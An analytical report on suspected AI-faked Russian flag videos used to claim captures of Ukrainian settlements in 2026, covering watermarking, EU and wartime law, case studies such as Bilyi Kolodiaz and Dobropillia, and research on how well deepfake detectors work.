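Many companies, including OpenAI, also use a standard called C2PA to embed a signed record of which tool made the file. The signature makes tampering detectable, but it can't stop anyone from deleting the record, which is often lost by accident anyway. Compressing a video for sending or recording it from a screen creates a new file, usually without the record. Telegram's phone apps normally compress videos before sending them. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video to eight large social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real.

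A missing record proves nothing, because most genuine drone footage never had one. Finding one would be strong evidence, but a careful faker would remove it.

Some companies hide a watermark in the pixels themselves, as Google does with SynthID. This kind survives compression better, but only the right detector can read it, and Cheng and colleagues point out that not every model will add such a watermark. China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. A service may leave out the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility, and the rules don't cover services offered only abroad. It is unclear which version of Seedance, if any, the Russian makers used.

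OpenAI may have a better way to check whether the summer's clips came from Sora. When it launched Sora 2, it said its internal search tools could trace a video back to Sora with high accuracy. If those tools still work, they could settle the question, but ISW doesn't mention any such check.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes manipulated video of existing places or events that would falsely appear authentic, so it covers a video of a real village with an invented soldier. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, late in the summer period covered by ISW's count. At least 14 of the 35 videos in that count were from August, the most of any month.

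Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them. A Russian unit that fakes a capture could rely on this exclusion, and no European regulator could fine it in any case. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a blogger acting on his own account, because his purpose is arguably not exclusively military. The Act can apply to users outside the EU when people inside it use the output, but it is unlikely to be enforced against him while he stays in Russia.

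The Act has more influence over the companies that sell the tools. They must add machine-readable marks to their output, although amendments passed in 2026 gave systems already on the market some extra months to comply. A general video service sold in Europe does not count as military just because some of its customers are soldiers. But a compliant mark can disappear when someone compresses and reposts the clip.

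The law of war is even more permissive. Its main text, the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, binds both Russia and Ukraine. Article 37 allows ruses of war such as "camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation". A fake video that convinces Ukrainian commanders they have lost a village would normally be a lawful ruse.

The same article forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by making him believe that the law protects him, or that he must protect someone else, and then betraying that trust. Pretending to surrender is the standard example. It would be perfidy if Russian soldiers circulated a fake video of their own surrender and then shot the Ukrainians who came to collect them. A false claim to have captured a village is not perfidy, because it offers nobody legal protection.

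The Pyskunivka clip, with its supposed Ukrainian prisoners, is a harder case. It still isn't perfidy unless somebody used it to lure an enemy into a trap, but Article 39 also prohibits using enemy uniforms to assist military operations. Its drafters had real clothing in mind, and the rule probably doesn't cover uniforms that exist only on a screen.

Neither article covers an officer who sends a fake video to his own headquarters. The rules on ruses and perfidy protect the enemy, so lying to a superior is a matter for Russian military discipline.

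## What happened in the best documented cases?

A video can be real even if the claim it supports is false, so each needs its own evidence. In most of the well-known cases, the evidence that Russia did not hold the place is better than the evidence that anyone used AI. ISW and CIT both followed the summer's videos closely and often disagreed about whether AI was used. When ISW suspected AI, CIT tended to think the videos showed real soldiers on a dangerous mission.

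### Kostiantynivka and Kupiansk in June

Kostiantynivka lies at the southern end of the fortress belt and was the main target of the Russian offensive in June 2026. On 11 June, the day before Russia Day, Russian soldiers posted many flag videos from the western half of the city, which they later deleted. They had filmed the videos in May, according to the *Sitrep for June 8-15, 2026* (2026) by Conflict Intelligence Team (CIT). CIT doesn't normally accept flag videos as evidence of control, but it made an exception for these because there were so many and they matched its other information. It concluded that Russia had almost complete control of the western part of the city.

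ISW says it first saw AI-altered flag videos that same day. These may have been the same batch or different videos. If they were the same batch, the two groups reached opposite conclusions about them.

A Ukrainian general's account suggests that at least some of the flag-bearers were real. Brigadier General Oleksandr Bakulin, commander of Ukraine's 19th Army Corps, said Russia's 4th Separate Motorized Rifle Brigade had recently published a high-quality video of its soldiers with flags, and that Ukrainian forces had struck those soldiers soon afterwards.

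On 15 June the Russian Ministry of Defence claimed Dovha Balka, a village south-west of Kostiantynivka. Footage that appeared the same day showed soldiers holding flags in the village and at two places in the west and south-west of the city. In ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 15, 2026* (2026), analysts wrote that they had "reason to believe" the videos "may be AI-generated", which would fit earlier Russian practice. This is only a suspicion, because they did not describe a fault in the picture or report a result from detection software.

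The claim to the village was probably false. A Ukrainian military observer, Kostiantyn Mashovets, had just reported that Ukrainian troops had cleared Dovha Balka of infiltrators, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 10, 2026* (2026). He also thought the Russians had probably broken through in the western part of the city, so he wasn't simply being optimistic. More than two months later, DeepState's map showed only small Russian advances around Dovha Balka, according to Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for August 24-27, 2026* (2026).

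Bakulin said 93 to 153 Russians were inside Kostiantynivka and called estimates of 250 to 300 somewhat exaggerated. According to ISW, he said Russian commanders had already reported the city as captured and were now attacking to make those reports true.

ISW was more confident about a series of clips from further north, which it called "likely" AI-generated. Russian sources published the clips on 14 June, showing soldiers from the 1st Guards Tank Army with flags in six settlements near Kupiansk and the town of Borova. Conflict Intelligence Team, covering the same days, mentioned flag videos from two of the six, Kivsharivka and Hlushkivka, in a passage about Russian infiltration, but did not suggest that they might be AI-generated.

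One of the other four was Kupiansk-Vuzlovyi, where the flag was supposedly raised in the east of the settlement. The next day, footage appeared of Ukrainian forces striking a Russian soldier on its eastern outskirts, and ISW itself accepted that he had infiltrated. This doesn't make the flag clip genuine, but at least one Russian soldier had been near the claimed location.

### Kostiantynivka and the meeting of 3 July

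On the evening of 3 July, Putin visited a forward command post and met Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, and several front-line commanders. The ministry announced the "complete liberation" of Kostiantynivka to coincide with the visit. At the meeting, Putin accused Kyiv of inventing successes.

Much of the meeting consisted of detailed accounts of the city. Major General Anton Grunis, who commands the 4th Brigade, and Colonel Alexander Kartakavin, who commands the 6th Motorized Rifle Division, told Putin which battalions had taken which factories, churches and neighbourhoods. Commanders also said their troops had passed Kostiantynivka and reached the edge of Oleksiievo-Druzhkivka, the next settlement to the north-west, and that other troops had entered Dobropillia. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 4, 2026* (2026) put the nearest Russian forces about seven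 kilometres from Dobropillia.

The General Staff's map was legible on camera, though Russian officials usually blur such maps. Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for June 29-July 6, 2026* (2026) links the unblurred map to Putin's planned call to Donald Trump and an upcoming NATO summit.

On the same day the ministry published at least 10 clips of soldiers holding flags in different parts of Kostiantynivka. ISW wrote on 4 July that it could not tell whether much of the new footage had been altered with AI. By September it had judged at least four clips from 3 and 4 July suspect, and detection software may have supported that judgment for some of them. But the main text of its study does not identify the four clips, so a reader can't tell whether any of the ministry's 10 are among them.

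Conflict Intelligence Team treated the ministry's clips as real. It described soldiers staying close to buildings, waving the flag briefly and hurrying back into cover, as they would if they feared drones. This reading is sensible but not conclusive, because a faker would also want the soldiers to appear only briefly.

ISW and CIT agreed that Russia did not hold the city. Just before the announcement, ISW found a Russian presence in 36.98 percent of it, including areas that Russian soldiers had only infiltrated, according to its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 1, 2026* (2026). CIT considered the south-western part and the north-eastern outskirts Russian-held and the rest contested. Ukraine answered the flag clips with its own videos from the city centre.

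ISW had several reasons unrelated to AI for rejecting the claim. When Russian troops take an area, footage of Ukrainian strikes on their new positions usually follows, but there was none from large parts of Kostiantynivka. ISW had also not seen Russian troops using vehicles, mortars or artillery inside the city. Many flag clips ended too soon to show what happened to the soldiers. Despite the ministry's claim, some Russian commanders and bloggers were still talking about Ukrainian positions in the city on 3 and 4 July.

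Still, the claim made with the flags on 3 July was premature, but it gave a fair idea of where the battle was heading. Some CIT members had expected most of Kostiantynivka to fall by the middle of the summer. On 29 July, Ukrainian and Russian positions were still mixed together across large parts of the city, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 29, 2026* (2026). By the end of August, ISW estimated that Russian forces were present in 72.23 percent of the city, again counting infiltration, and said the capture was still incomplete.

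The Ukrainian flag clip that the Russian army denounced in mid-July concerns the same battle. *Минобороны раскрыло фейк о поднятии флага Украины в Константиновке* (2026), published in the Russian government's newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, gives one more argument, that the soldiers' uniforms were too clean for men who had been fighting. This is weak evidence, since soldiers might well change their clothes before filming an address. The ministry's other reasons are also purely visual. Even if the clip is fake, Ukrainian troops were still in Kostiantynivka at the time.

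### The other flags of early July

The ministry also made smaller claims around the time of the meeting. On 3 July it announced the capture of Oleksandrivka, a village in Dnipropetrovsk Oblast, and published clips of soldiers raising flags there. The village was 15 kilometres from the nearest known Russian infiltration, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 3, 2026* (2026). ISW was not ready to say whether AI had altered the footage, but thought it fitted the pattern. Conflict Intelligence Team accepted that Russian soldiers had filmed their flags in the village, and added that Ukrainian drones often quickly kill soldiers who do this.

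Fifteen kilometres is a long way to carry a flag on foot with drones overhead. Some assault groups do get that far, but the clips are the only evidence that these soldiers did, so ISW's caution seems wiser than CIT's trust.

On 4 July the ministry published footage of flags in four villages near Borova that Gerasimov had claimed the evening before. ISW again declined to say whether the footage was altered. Russian sources had already shown a flag in one of the villages, Shyikivka, in the "likely" AI-generated series of 14 June, almost three weeks before Gerasimov announced its capture to Putin.

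### Bilyi Kolodiaz, 27 July

The clearest fake of the summer was a video about Bilyi Kolodiaz, a settlement south-east of Vovchansk in Kharkiv Oblast. On 27 July the military blogger Divgen, whose Telegram channel had more than 75,000 subscribers, posted drone footage that appeared to show a soldier with a Russian flag on the settlement's eastern outskirts. Citing "our own sources", Divgen said a battalion of the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment and assault detachments called Storm-V had captured the settlement.

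Several analysts matched the landscape to Bilyi Kolodiaz, but GeoConfirmed concluded that somebody had added the soldier to footage from a reconnaissance drone, The Insider reported. At one point he disappears for no visible reason, and then the flag disappears too. If he had ducked into a trench or behind a wall, he would presumably have taken the flag with him.

A researcher known as Playfra compared the video with a satellite image and found that the soldier was about three metres wide, which is wider than a man with his arms stretched out. The measurement is rough, but an error large enough to explain that width would also make the buildings the wrong size.

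Detection software also indicated possible AI use, though less firmly than some later accounts suggest. According to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 28, 2026* (2026), the software indicated that AI "may" have modified or generated the footage, and ISW said it could not guarantee that the footage was genuine. ArmyInform, the Ukrainian defence ministry's news agency, cited a geolocator who called the clip AI-altered. Russian sources also called it AI-altered, which is stronger evidence because they had no obvious interest in embarrassing their own army. Three days after the clip appeared, a Russian source reported that the regiment's commander had lost his job over it.

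The Russian ministry claimed Bilyi Kolodiaz about a week after the video, even though by then anyone following the war on Telegram could have known that the video was fake. NV reported that Ukraine's General Staff said Russian forces were 10 kilometres outside the settlement. DeepState had marked it as under full Ukrainian control.

The General Staff's 10-kilometre figure may be slightly misleading. Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for July 31-August 3, 2026* (2026) reported that isolated Russian assault troops were "only just reaching" Bilyi Kolodiaz. Both statements can be true if the General Staff measured from the main Russian positions and ignored the lone soldiers ahead of them. So a few Russians may have been nearby when the ministry made its claim, but they had not captured the settlement.

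The Insider also described a similar clip from Khrystoforivka that a Ukrainian Telegram channel considered an AI fake. The soldier wears no helmet, his flag unfurls although there is no wind, and he vanishes from the head down. A real soldier might carelessly go without a helmet, but the vanishing is much harder to explain.

### Two soldiers who were probably real

Two other clips from the same week also came from surprising places. One shows a Russian soldier with a flag almost in the centre of Vodianske, a village south of Dobropillia and far from any confirmed Russian position. Analysts in Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for July 27-31, 2026* (2026) considered whether Ukraine had quietly abandoned the village or Russian troops had made a local breakthrough. They thought a breakthrough more likely but could not confirm it, and they did not treat one soldier as proof of capture.

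In the other clip, a Russian soldier stands in front of a sign that reads "Druzhkivka". The sign is in Oleksiievo-Druzhkivka, just beyond the northern edge of Kostiantynivka and several kilometres short of the city of Druzhkivka. Ukrainian troops later reported that they had captured the man. If they did, the evidence that he is real is about as strong as for anyone in these videos. But his clip is also misleading, because a viewer who doesn't know the area will probably think he has reached the city.

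### August

On 12 August Zelensky announced that Ukraine had finished a counteroffensive around Oleksandrivka and liberated 26 settlements. Two days later a Russian source denied this with suspect footage, a montage of Russian soldiers supposedly still holding some of the settlements.

The detection software flagged the scenes for six settlements with high confidence: Novomykolaivka and Zlahoda in Dnipropetrovsk Oblast, and Pryvilne, Rybne, Krasnohirske and Novohryhorivka in Zaporizhzhia Oblast. The evidence is weaker for the other five places in the montage, but ISW considered all 11 liberated. Real Russian soldiers had certainly been in some of them before, including the two men whom Ukrainian forces struck in Zlahoda in the spring, so somebody who had missed the counteroffensive could easily have found the montage plausible.

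Some evidence from outside ISW indicates that Ukraine had advanced in this area. Conflict Intelligence Team concluded that Ukrainian troops had moved forward, based on June footage of Russian drones striking Ukrainian positions near Novohryhorivka. The footage doesn't establish who held each village in mid-August, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Russian forces had never left. The montage is one of the stronger cases, at least for the six villages.

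Two other August clips have visible faults. On 24 August the blogger Voin DV posted footage of badly proportioned soldiers raising flags in Dolynka, in Zaporizhzhia Oblast. The blogger Southern Republic posted a clip from Mykolaipillia, in Donetsk Oblast, in which a Russian flag seems to melt into a roof. ISW dates the Mykolaipillia clip to 20 August in its text and 24 August in a caption. The evidence that these two clips are fake is stronger than the evidence about who controlled either place, because ISW says only that most of the places in such videos were still Ukrainian on 31 August.

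On 27 August, Gerasimov announced the capture of Pyskunivka, a village east of Sloviansk. Detection software found with high confidence that AI had altered several scenes of Russian soldiers there. ISW cites Pyskunivka as an example of Russia claiming ground beyond its actual front line.

This was the second suspect video to feature Pyskunivka. The August finding is stronger than the case against the May clip of supposed prisoners, because it concerns particular scenes and comes from software that ISW ran or consulted. But it doesn't show that Gerasimov had seen or relied on the footage.

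### Sviatohirsk, September

The Sviatohirsk footage of 5 September was meant to show that Russia held the town, a claim that was unusually easy to disprove. General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, went there himself. He could hardly have done so if Russia had been in control, though his visit doesn't prove that every street was safe. According to Журавльов, Russia's pro-war community also rejected the claim.

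Журавльов calls the Sviatohirsk footage an AI fake. ISW had called it "archival and doctored", which could equally describe old clips and ordinary editing. The case is a clear example of a false claim, but it is unclear whether the video was altered with AI.

### Dobropillia, October and November

For months, Russia had claimed more progress around Dobropillia than its army had made. Commanders told Putin on 3 July that their troops had entered the town and the nearby village of Hannivka. In late August the ministry announced the capture of Hannivka but released only combat footage, which did not confirm even partial control. Individual Russian soldiers were infiltrating the village by then, according to Conflict Intelligence Team.

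In mid-October the ministry published the clip that became the Financial Times' main example. It shows a soldier waving the Russian tricolour from the window of a badly damaged building. The flag then suddenly changes position, as if somebody had detached it from the pole and reattached it by the opposite edge. According to NV, Ruslan Leviev of CIT ruled out video compression and sensor errors because of this change.

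Leviev's reasoning is sound. Compression discards fine detail and reuses parts of neighbouring frames, which can blur a flag, break it into blocks or make it stutter, but would not turn it round on its pole. A video model could do that if it failed to keep the flag's edges consistent between frames. A clumsy cut between two takes might also make the flag change position suddenly, but the soldier would probably change position too. The clip is very likely to have been manipulated, and AI is the most likely tool, but the public evidence is mainly one expert's reading of a few frames.

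Ukraine rejected the claim on 20 October, around the time Putin announced the capture. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, said Dobropillia was still Ukrainian and called the Russian reports fabrications. The National Guard said it firmly held the surrounding settlements, including Zolotyi Kolodiaz, Petrivka and Novotroitske. It added that Russian soldiers sometimes crept into the outskirts of villages in pairs to film themselves with flags, and that Ukrainian forces then killed them.

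The National Guard's statement neither supports nor contradicts the AI explanation. The Guard was describing real soldiers with real flags, but in villages around Dobropillia, while the ministry's clip supposedly shows the town itself. Still, real footage and AI fakes could both come from the same few square kilometres in the same month.

Later reporting supports Ukraine's account of who held the town. The newsletter Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, found no firm Russian presence in Dobropillia on 30 November. The nearest Russian-held ground was 1.7 kilometres south-east of the centre, where it had been a week earlier, and the main road north was clear. The newsletter draws on Ukrainian military data, so it isn't independent of Ukraine. However, it also includes bad news for Ukraine, reporting that Russia gained 7.3 square kilometres along the Dobropillia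 and Druzhkivka axes that week, more than twice the recent average.

It also says that no Russian assault groups were likely to "remain" in the town, which suggests that some had got in earlier. A Russian soldier may have reached a window in Dobropillia in the autumn, but Russia had still not captured the town by the end of November, about six weeks after the ministry published the clip.

### Druzhkivka, 15 November

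The last case, the artillery clip that ISW cited as AI-doctored, is not a flag video. The blogger who posted it credited the supposed strike to the 3rd Army Corps, which ISW had already linked to suspected fakes from the fortress belt, according to Katola.

The clip is weak evidence of a Russian advance. Armies shell places that the enemy holds, so a Russian strike in Druzhkivka, whether real or fake, implies that Ukrainian troops are there. At most, it could suggest that Russian guns had come within range. The clip does show that the practice had spread beyond videos of flags by November, so analysts who had learned to look for melting cloth and floating feet also had to consider whether explosions were real.

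The table lists the main cases by date and separates control of the place from the evidence that somebody faked the video.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Claim and origin of the clip | What looks wrong | Who held the place | Evidence of fakery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | Dovha Balka and western Kostiantynivka | Ministry claimed the village; Russian sources circulated flag clips | No specific fault named | Ukrainians had reportedly cleared the village; both armies were in the city | Weak: a suspicion |
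| 3–4 July | Kostiantynivka | Putin and the ministry claimed the whole city; the ministry alone posted at least 10 clips | Many clips end abruptly | Mostly contested | Disputed: at least four clips are suspect, but other analysts accept the ministry's footage |
| 27 July | Bilyi Kolodiaz | Blogger Divgen posted the clip; the ministry claimed the place a week later | Soldier three metres wide; he vanishes, then the flag | Ukraine, with lone Russians arriving by early August | Very strong |
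| 14 August | 11 settlements around Oleksandrivka | A Russian source claimed that Russian troops were still there | Software flagged scenes from six settlements | Ukraine | Strong for six, weaker for five |
| 27 August | Pyskunivka | Gerasimov claimed the village; clips purported to show Russians there | Software flagged several scenes | Beyond the Russian front line | Strong |
| 5 September | Sviatohirsk | A Russian source claimed the town | Old and doctored footage | Ukraine | Strong for doctoring, thin for AI |
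| Mid-October | Dobropillia | Ministry posted the clip; Putin announced the capture | Flag jumps to its opposite edge | Ukraine, at least to the end of November | Strong for manipulation, circumstantial for AI |
| 15 November | Druzhkivka | A blogger claimed an artillery strike | Not a flag video; reportedly AI-doctored | Ukraine | Moderate: one institute's judgement |

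## How can analysts tell that a video was faked?

ISW's September study remains the main count of these videos. It lists 35 suspected cases from 1 June to 30 August 2026: eight from June, 13 from July and 14 from August. In at least 10 cases, a high-confidence software result also supports the suspicion.

### What ISW's count leaves out

The faked videos seem to have appeared at a fairly steady rate all summer, even after analysts and Russian bloggers had publicly debunked the Bilyi Kolodiaz clip. The monthly totals rise steadily, but ISW saw the first video on 11 June, and eight videos in the last 20 days of June is almost the same daily rate as 13 in all of July.

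ISW does not name its software, give its error rates or explain what score counts as "high confidence". It also does not say how many of the 35 videos it ran through the software. The other 25 or so may have passed, produced an unclear result or not been tested.

ISW also doesn't report how many flag videos Russian sources posted over the summer, so its count of 35 doesn't show what share were suspect. The total was probably well above 35, since the Russian Ministry of Defence alone posted at least 10 from Kostiantynivka in one day.

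ISW does not explain how it chose the videos it examined. This affects its finding that Ukraine still held most of the places in the suspect clips. Analysts naturally look harder at a flag far beyond the front line than at one in a village that Russia took last month. If ISW's analysts did so, the finding partly reflects which videos they chose.

The study's notes link to many of the original posts, so outsiders can check some of the work. The notes also contain errors. One of the eight links supporting the June figure appears twice. Telegram numbers a channel's posts in order, but a ministry post that ISW dates to 3 or 4 July has a lower number than one it lists under June, so at least one of the dates is wrong. Errors like these probably wouldn't change the monthly figures by more than one or two.

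The true number of fakes is probably above 35, but that is a guess about clips nobody has identified. ISW thinks the number is higher because the software misses visible alterations. That is a good reason to think 10 is too low, but the 35 already include clips that only the observers caught. A better reason is that nobody can count a fake without a visible fault, and ISW adds that suspect footage increasingly gets past the software's pixel checks. However, some of the 25 clips that only the observers caught may be genuine, and CIT saw real soldiers in footage from the same weeks.

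### Faults that a viewer can see

A visual flaw is evidence of AI only if nothing more ordinary is likely to have caused it, and real drone video has many flaws. When compression discards fine detail, the legs of a small soldier in drab clothing can seem to disappear against the rubble, or his whole body can briefly blend into the ground.

Cameras also produce faults that superficially resemble AI errors. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) lists four: a lens that keeps shifting focus, colour fringes along sharp edges, grain in poor light, and a slant in fast-moving objects because the sensor reads the picture line by line.

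The most useful anomalies concern size or the way a solid object behaves over many frames, such as a man three metres wide or a flag that turns round on its pole, because compression and cheap lenses don't cause them. Smeared outlines and missing feet are weaker evidence, especially in a copy that has passed through several channels.

People also often miss fakes. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. They gave nine video models the first frame and a written description of each clip, and the models generated what happened next. Twenty reviewers then judged a random mix of real and generated clips. They recognised 60.3 percent of the generated clips and wrongly called 22.8 percent of the real ones generated. They recognised only 40.7 percent of the clips made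 by Seedance 2.0, which belongs to one of the two model families that ISW's software named.

Expertise didn't help in a smaller test by Liu and colleagues. They showed 22 clips, 12 of them fake, to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists. The students got 55.0 percent right and the specialists 52.1 percent. Neither group did noticeably better than the 54.5 percent they would have scored by calling every clip fake, though the test is too small to rank the two groups.

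Unlike the undergraduates, ISW's analysts know what drone footage of this war usually looks like, and they can check a clip frame by frame against a satellite image. They are probably much better at spotting fakes. Still, ISW hasn't published any test of how often they are right, and about 25 of its 35 cases depend on their visual judgment.

### What detection software measures

Detection software gives each clip a score, and the user sets the threshold above which a clip counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine clips. Describing how well a tool works at a given threshold therefore requires both the share of fakes it catches and the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags.

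Researchers often sum up a detection tool's performance across all thresholds in one figure, the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine clip. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool gets 1.

The test by Liu and colleagues comes fairly close to the conditions of the flag videos. About 70 percent of its 10,000 clips, which include wartime footage, are fake. A model generated some of the fakes from the first frame of a real video. Others are real videos in which AI replaced a person, changed the lighting or extended the action. Every clip went through a simulated chain of one to 20 social media uploads.

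Liu and colleagues then ran 18 detectors on the clips, setting each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the genuine ones. The best detector, WaveRep, caught 14.1 percent of the fakes. The second best caught 11.4 percent, and none of the other 16 caught more than 4 percent.

Compression explains much of WaveRep's failure, because WaveRep relies on faint traces in the picture's fine texture that compression tends to discard. Its AUC on these clips was 0.93 before any simulated uploads, but close to 0.5 after five. Compression hardly affected another detector, D3, which measures how the picture changes over time, but D3's AUC was only about 0.69 to begin with. At its normal setting, D3 flagged 44 percent of the real videos as fake. Its false-alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher for real videos with camera faults than for ordinary ones.

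Fakes can also be harder to detect in war footage. Some newer detectors use an AI model that can reason about whether a scene is plausible. For two of the best, the share of fakes caught was about 13 percentage points lower in footage of war, crime and disasters than in other footage. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the low quality and chaotic movement of such scenes, which are also common in genuine footage of these events.

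These results don't transfer directly to ISW's work. All 18 detectors have publicly available code, so ISW's commercial tool is probably not among them and may be better. The test simulates compression by six platforms, but not by Telegram. Five uploads is also a long chain, since an analyst who downloads a clip from the first channel to post it may get a copy that has been compressed only once or twice.

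The evidence on light compression is mixed. The detector in *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) kept an average AUC above 0.92 even at the strongest of three settings, and *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) reports a fall of only about 0.01, from 0.85 to 0.84. But in a pilot with 32 pairs of videos, the second method's main measure dropped from 0.84 to 0.50, no better than guessing, when the frame rate fell from 30 to 10 frames per second.

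Liang and colleagues found a much larger effect. They tested five detector setups trained specifically to detect AI video. One round of format conversion reduced the average share of fakes caught from 46.0 to 29.9 percent. When the researchers also halved the resolution, cut the frame rate to eight frames per second and added a fake news badge, the share fell to 1.4 percent. Adding only the badge to the converted clips lowered the share from 29.9 to 14.0 percent. Telegram channels often stamp war footage with their own logos, which might have a similar effect.

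### When only the soldier is fake

The faked part of a flag video may be only a tiny part of the picture. A soldier 40 pixels tall and 15 wide covers less than a tenth of one percent of a 1,280-by-720-pixel frame, so software that judges the frame as a whole has very little fake imagery to detect.

Real source material can make detection harder even when a model generates the whole clip. Liang and colleagues tested detectors on clips from one video model. Specially trained detectors caught an average of 70.5 percent of clips when the model worked from text alone, 42.7 percent when it also had a real first frame, and 28.3 percent when it had real first and last frames. Older kinds of detector performed poorly in all three cases, without the same steady decline.

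Partial edits can be easier to catch than other fakes. In the test by Liu and colleagues, three detectors were better at finding videos with a replaced person than the other fakes. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) suggests a reason, although it covers still images. Many AI editing tools convert the whole picture into a compressed form and back again. This leaves a faint trace even in areas that the user didn't edit, and detectors mostly respond to that trace. When the researchers restored the original pixels outside the edited area, the scores of commercial detection tools fell from over 90 percent to about 55 percent, not far above chance.

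If the same holds for video, running an entire drone clip through a video model leaves traces throughout it, while pasting a generated soldier into the original footage leaves far fewer, even if the two clips look the same. ISW's 10 high-confidence cases may therefore be mostly clips that were run entirely through a model, which would make them a poor guide to the fakes that the software missed.

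The size of the edit also affects whether software can detect it. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors built for fully synthetic images on partly edited ones. Detectors trained on many different image generators reliably found medium and large edits, but a fake soldier in the distance would be a smaller edit.

A more promising approach is to look for the edit itself. *VICA* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides parts of a video, has a model predict them from their surroundings, and compares the predictions with the actual footage. A soldier who doesn't fit the street around him should produce a mismatch at that spot, so an analyst would know where to look.

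Genuine video can also produce large mismatches, so Lin's group trains the system to recognise the pattern of mismatches that edits produce. But the edits it trained on came from tools that fill gaps in a picture, such as the gap left when somebody removes an object, so it may not do as well at detecting an added soldier.

Comparing neighbouring frames would not single out the fake scenes in a flag montage, because every ordinary cut also produces a sudden change. In *Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams*, Umur, Güşlü and Delibasoglu (2026) tested this method as a way to find the boundaries of a short fake segment inside an otherwise authentic video. They found that existing datasets poorly represent such videos.

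### What a positive result is worth

Even when a detector's error rates are known, the chance that a result is correct depends on how common fakes are. In the following invented example, 30 percent of 1,000 clips are AI-altered, and a detector flags 60 percent of the altered clips and 5 percent of the genuine ones.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered clips | 180 | 120 | 300 |
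| Genuine clips | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

Of the 215 flagged clips, 180 are altered, so a flagged clip has an 84 percent chance of being altered. Of the 785 clips that the detector doesn't flag, 120 are altered, or 15 percent, which is about half the 30 percent rate among all the clips. If only 5 percent of all the clips were altered, most of the clips flagged by the same detector would be unaltered.

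The asymmetry is greater with WaveRep's results. Suppose again that 30 percent of clips are altered, but that the detector catches only 14.1 percent of them and flags 1 percent of the genuine ones. A flagged clip then has an 86 percent chance of being altered, while an unflagged clip has a 27 percent chance, barely less than the 30 percent before the test.

A detection tool that misses most fakes can still be trusted when it flags one, provided it rarely flags genuine videos. ISW's assessments of 10 videos may therefore be sound even if the software is poor at finding fakes. Readers can't judge this without the false-alarm rate for compressed drone footage, which ISW doesn't give. ISW could roughly estimate that rate by running the software on a few hundred drone clips from Telegram that it knows to be genuine.

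Montages give the software more chances to be wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per scene, a genuine montage of 11 scenes has a 43 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so one flagged scene would mean little. But the software flagged scenes from six of the 11 settlements in the montage of 14 August, and the chance of six or more false alarms out of 11 would be less than one in 100,000. Both figures assume that the errors are independent, which they may not be, because a type of compression that causes a false alarm in one scene could do the same in the next.

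Independence also matters when analysts combine evidence. In the first example, the odds that a clip was altered were 3 to 7 before the test. The detector flags altered clips 12 times as often as genuine ones, so a positive result raises the odds to 36 to 7. A positive result from a second, independent test of the same quality would raise them to 432 to 7, a probability of about 98 percent. A second detector that looks for the same traces as the first would raise the odds much less, because the two will tend to make the same mistakes, so it's better to add evidence of a different kind.

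### Evidence from outside the video

Playfra's measurement of the soldier in Bilyi Kolodiaz is a good example of a check that doesn't depend on pixel traces. If a house is 10 metres wide on a satellite image and 100 pixels wide in the video, a man beside it who is 30 pixels wide would be three metres across. The comparison works only if the man and the house are about equally far from the camera, and a careful faker can defeat it by making the soldier the right size.

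Satellite images can also help date a clip, for instance if a house has an intact roof in the video but an image taken before the clip's supposed date shows the roof in ruins. They are much less useful for finding the soldier, because a pixel in the sharpest commercial images covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so a standing man seen from above is only two or three pixels wide. He would also have to be outside, under a clear sky, when the satellite passed.

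Other footage from the same street is better evidence, though often there is none. Statements from either side are weak evidence unless they embarrass the speaker's own side, as the Russian bloggers' comments on Bilyi Kolodiaz did. The reported dismissals of Russian commanders could be strong evidence of fakery, since the army can question the soldiers involved. But outsiders can't connect the commander in the December report to a particular clip. ISW describes him as "an unspecified regiment commander" (quoted in Ryan, 2026, *Operation Whale, Russia’s Terror Campaign Against Ukrainian Cities and Fakes Abound*).

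### A fake video does not prove that the claim is false

Much of this outside evidence is about who held the place, not whether the video is real. In The Insider's account of Bilyi Kolodiaz, the vanishing soldier and his impossible width are evidence that the video was faked. DeepState's finding that Ukraine controlled the settlement is evidence that Russia had not captured it. The geolocation only shows which settlement appears in the video.

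A genuine video can support a false claim, as in Kupiansk in 2025. A unit that really does hold a village also has a good reason to fake a video of its flag there, because a soldier who goes outside to wave a real one may attract a Ukrainian drone. Western Kostiantynivka in June may be an example of faked clips supporting a largely true claim, if ISW was right to suspect AI in clips from there and CIT was right that Russia controlled nearly all of that part of the city.

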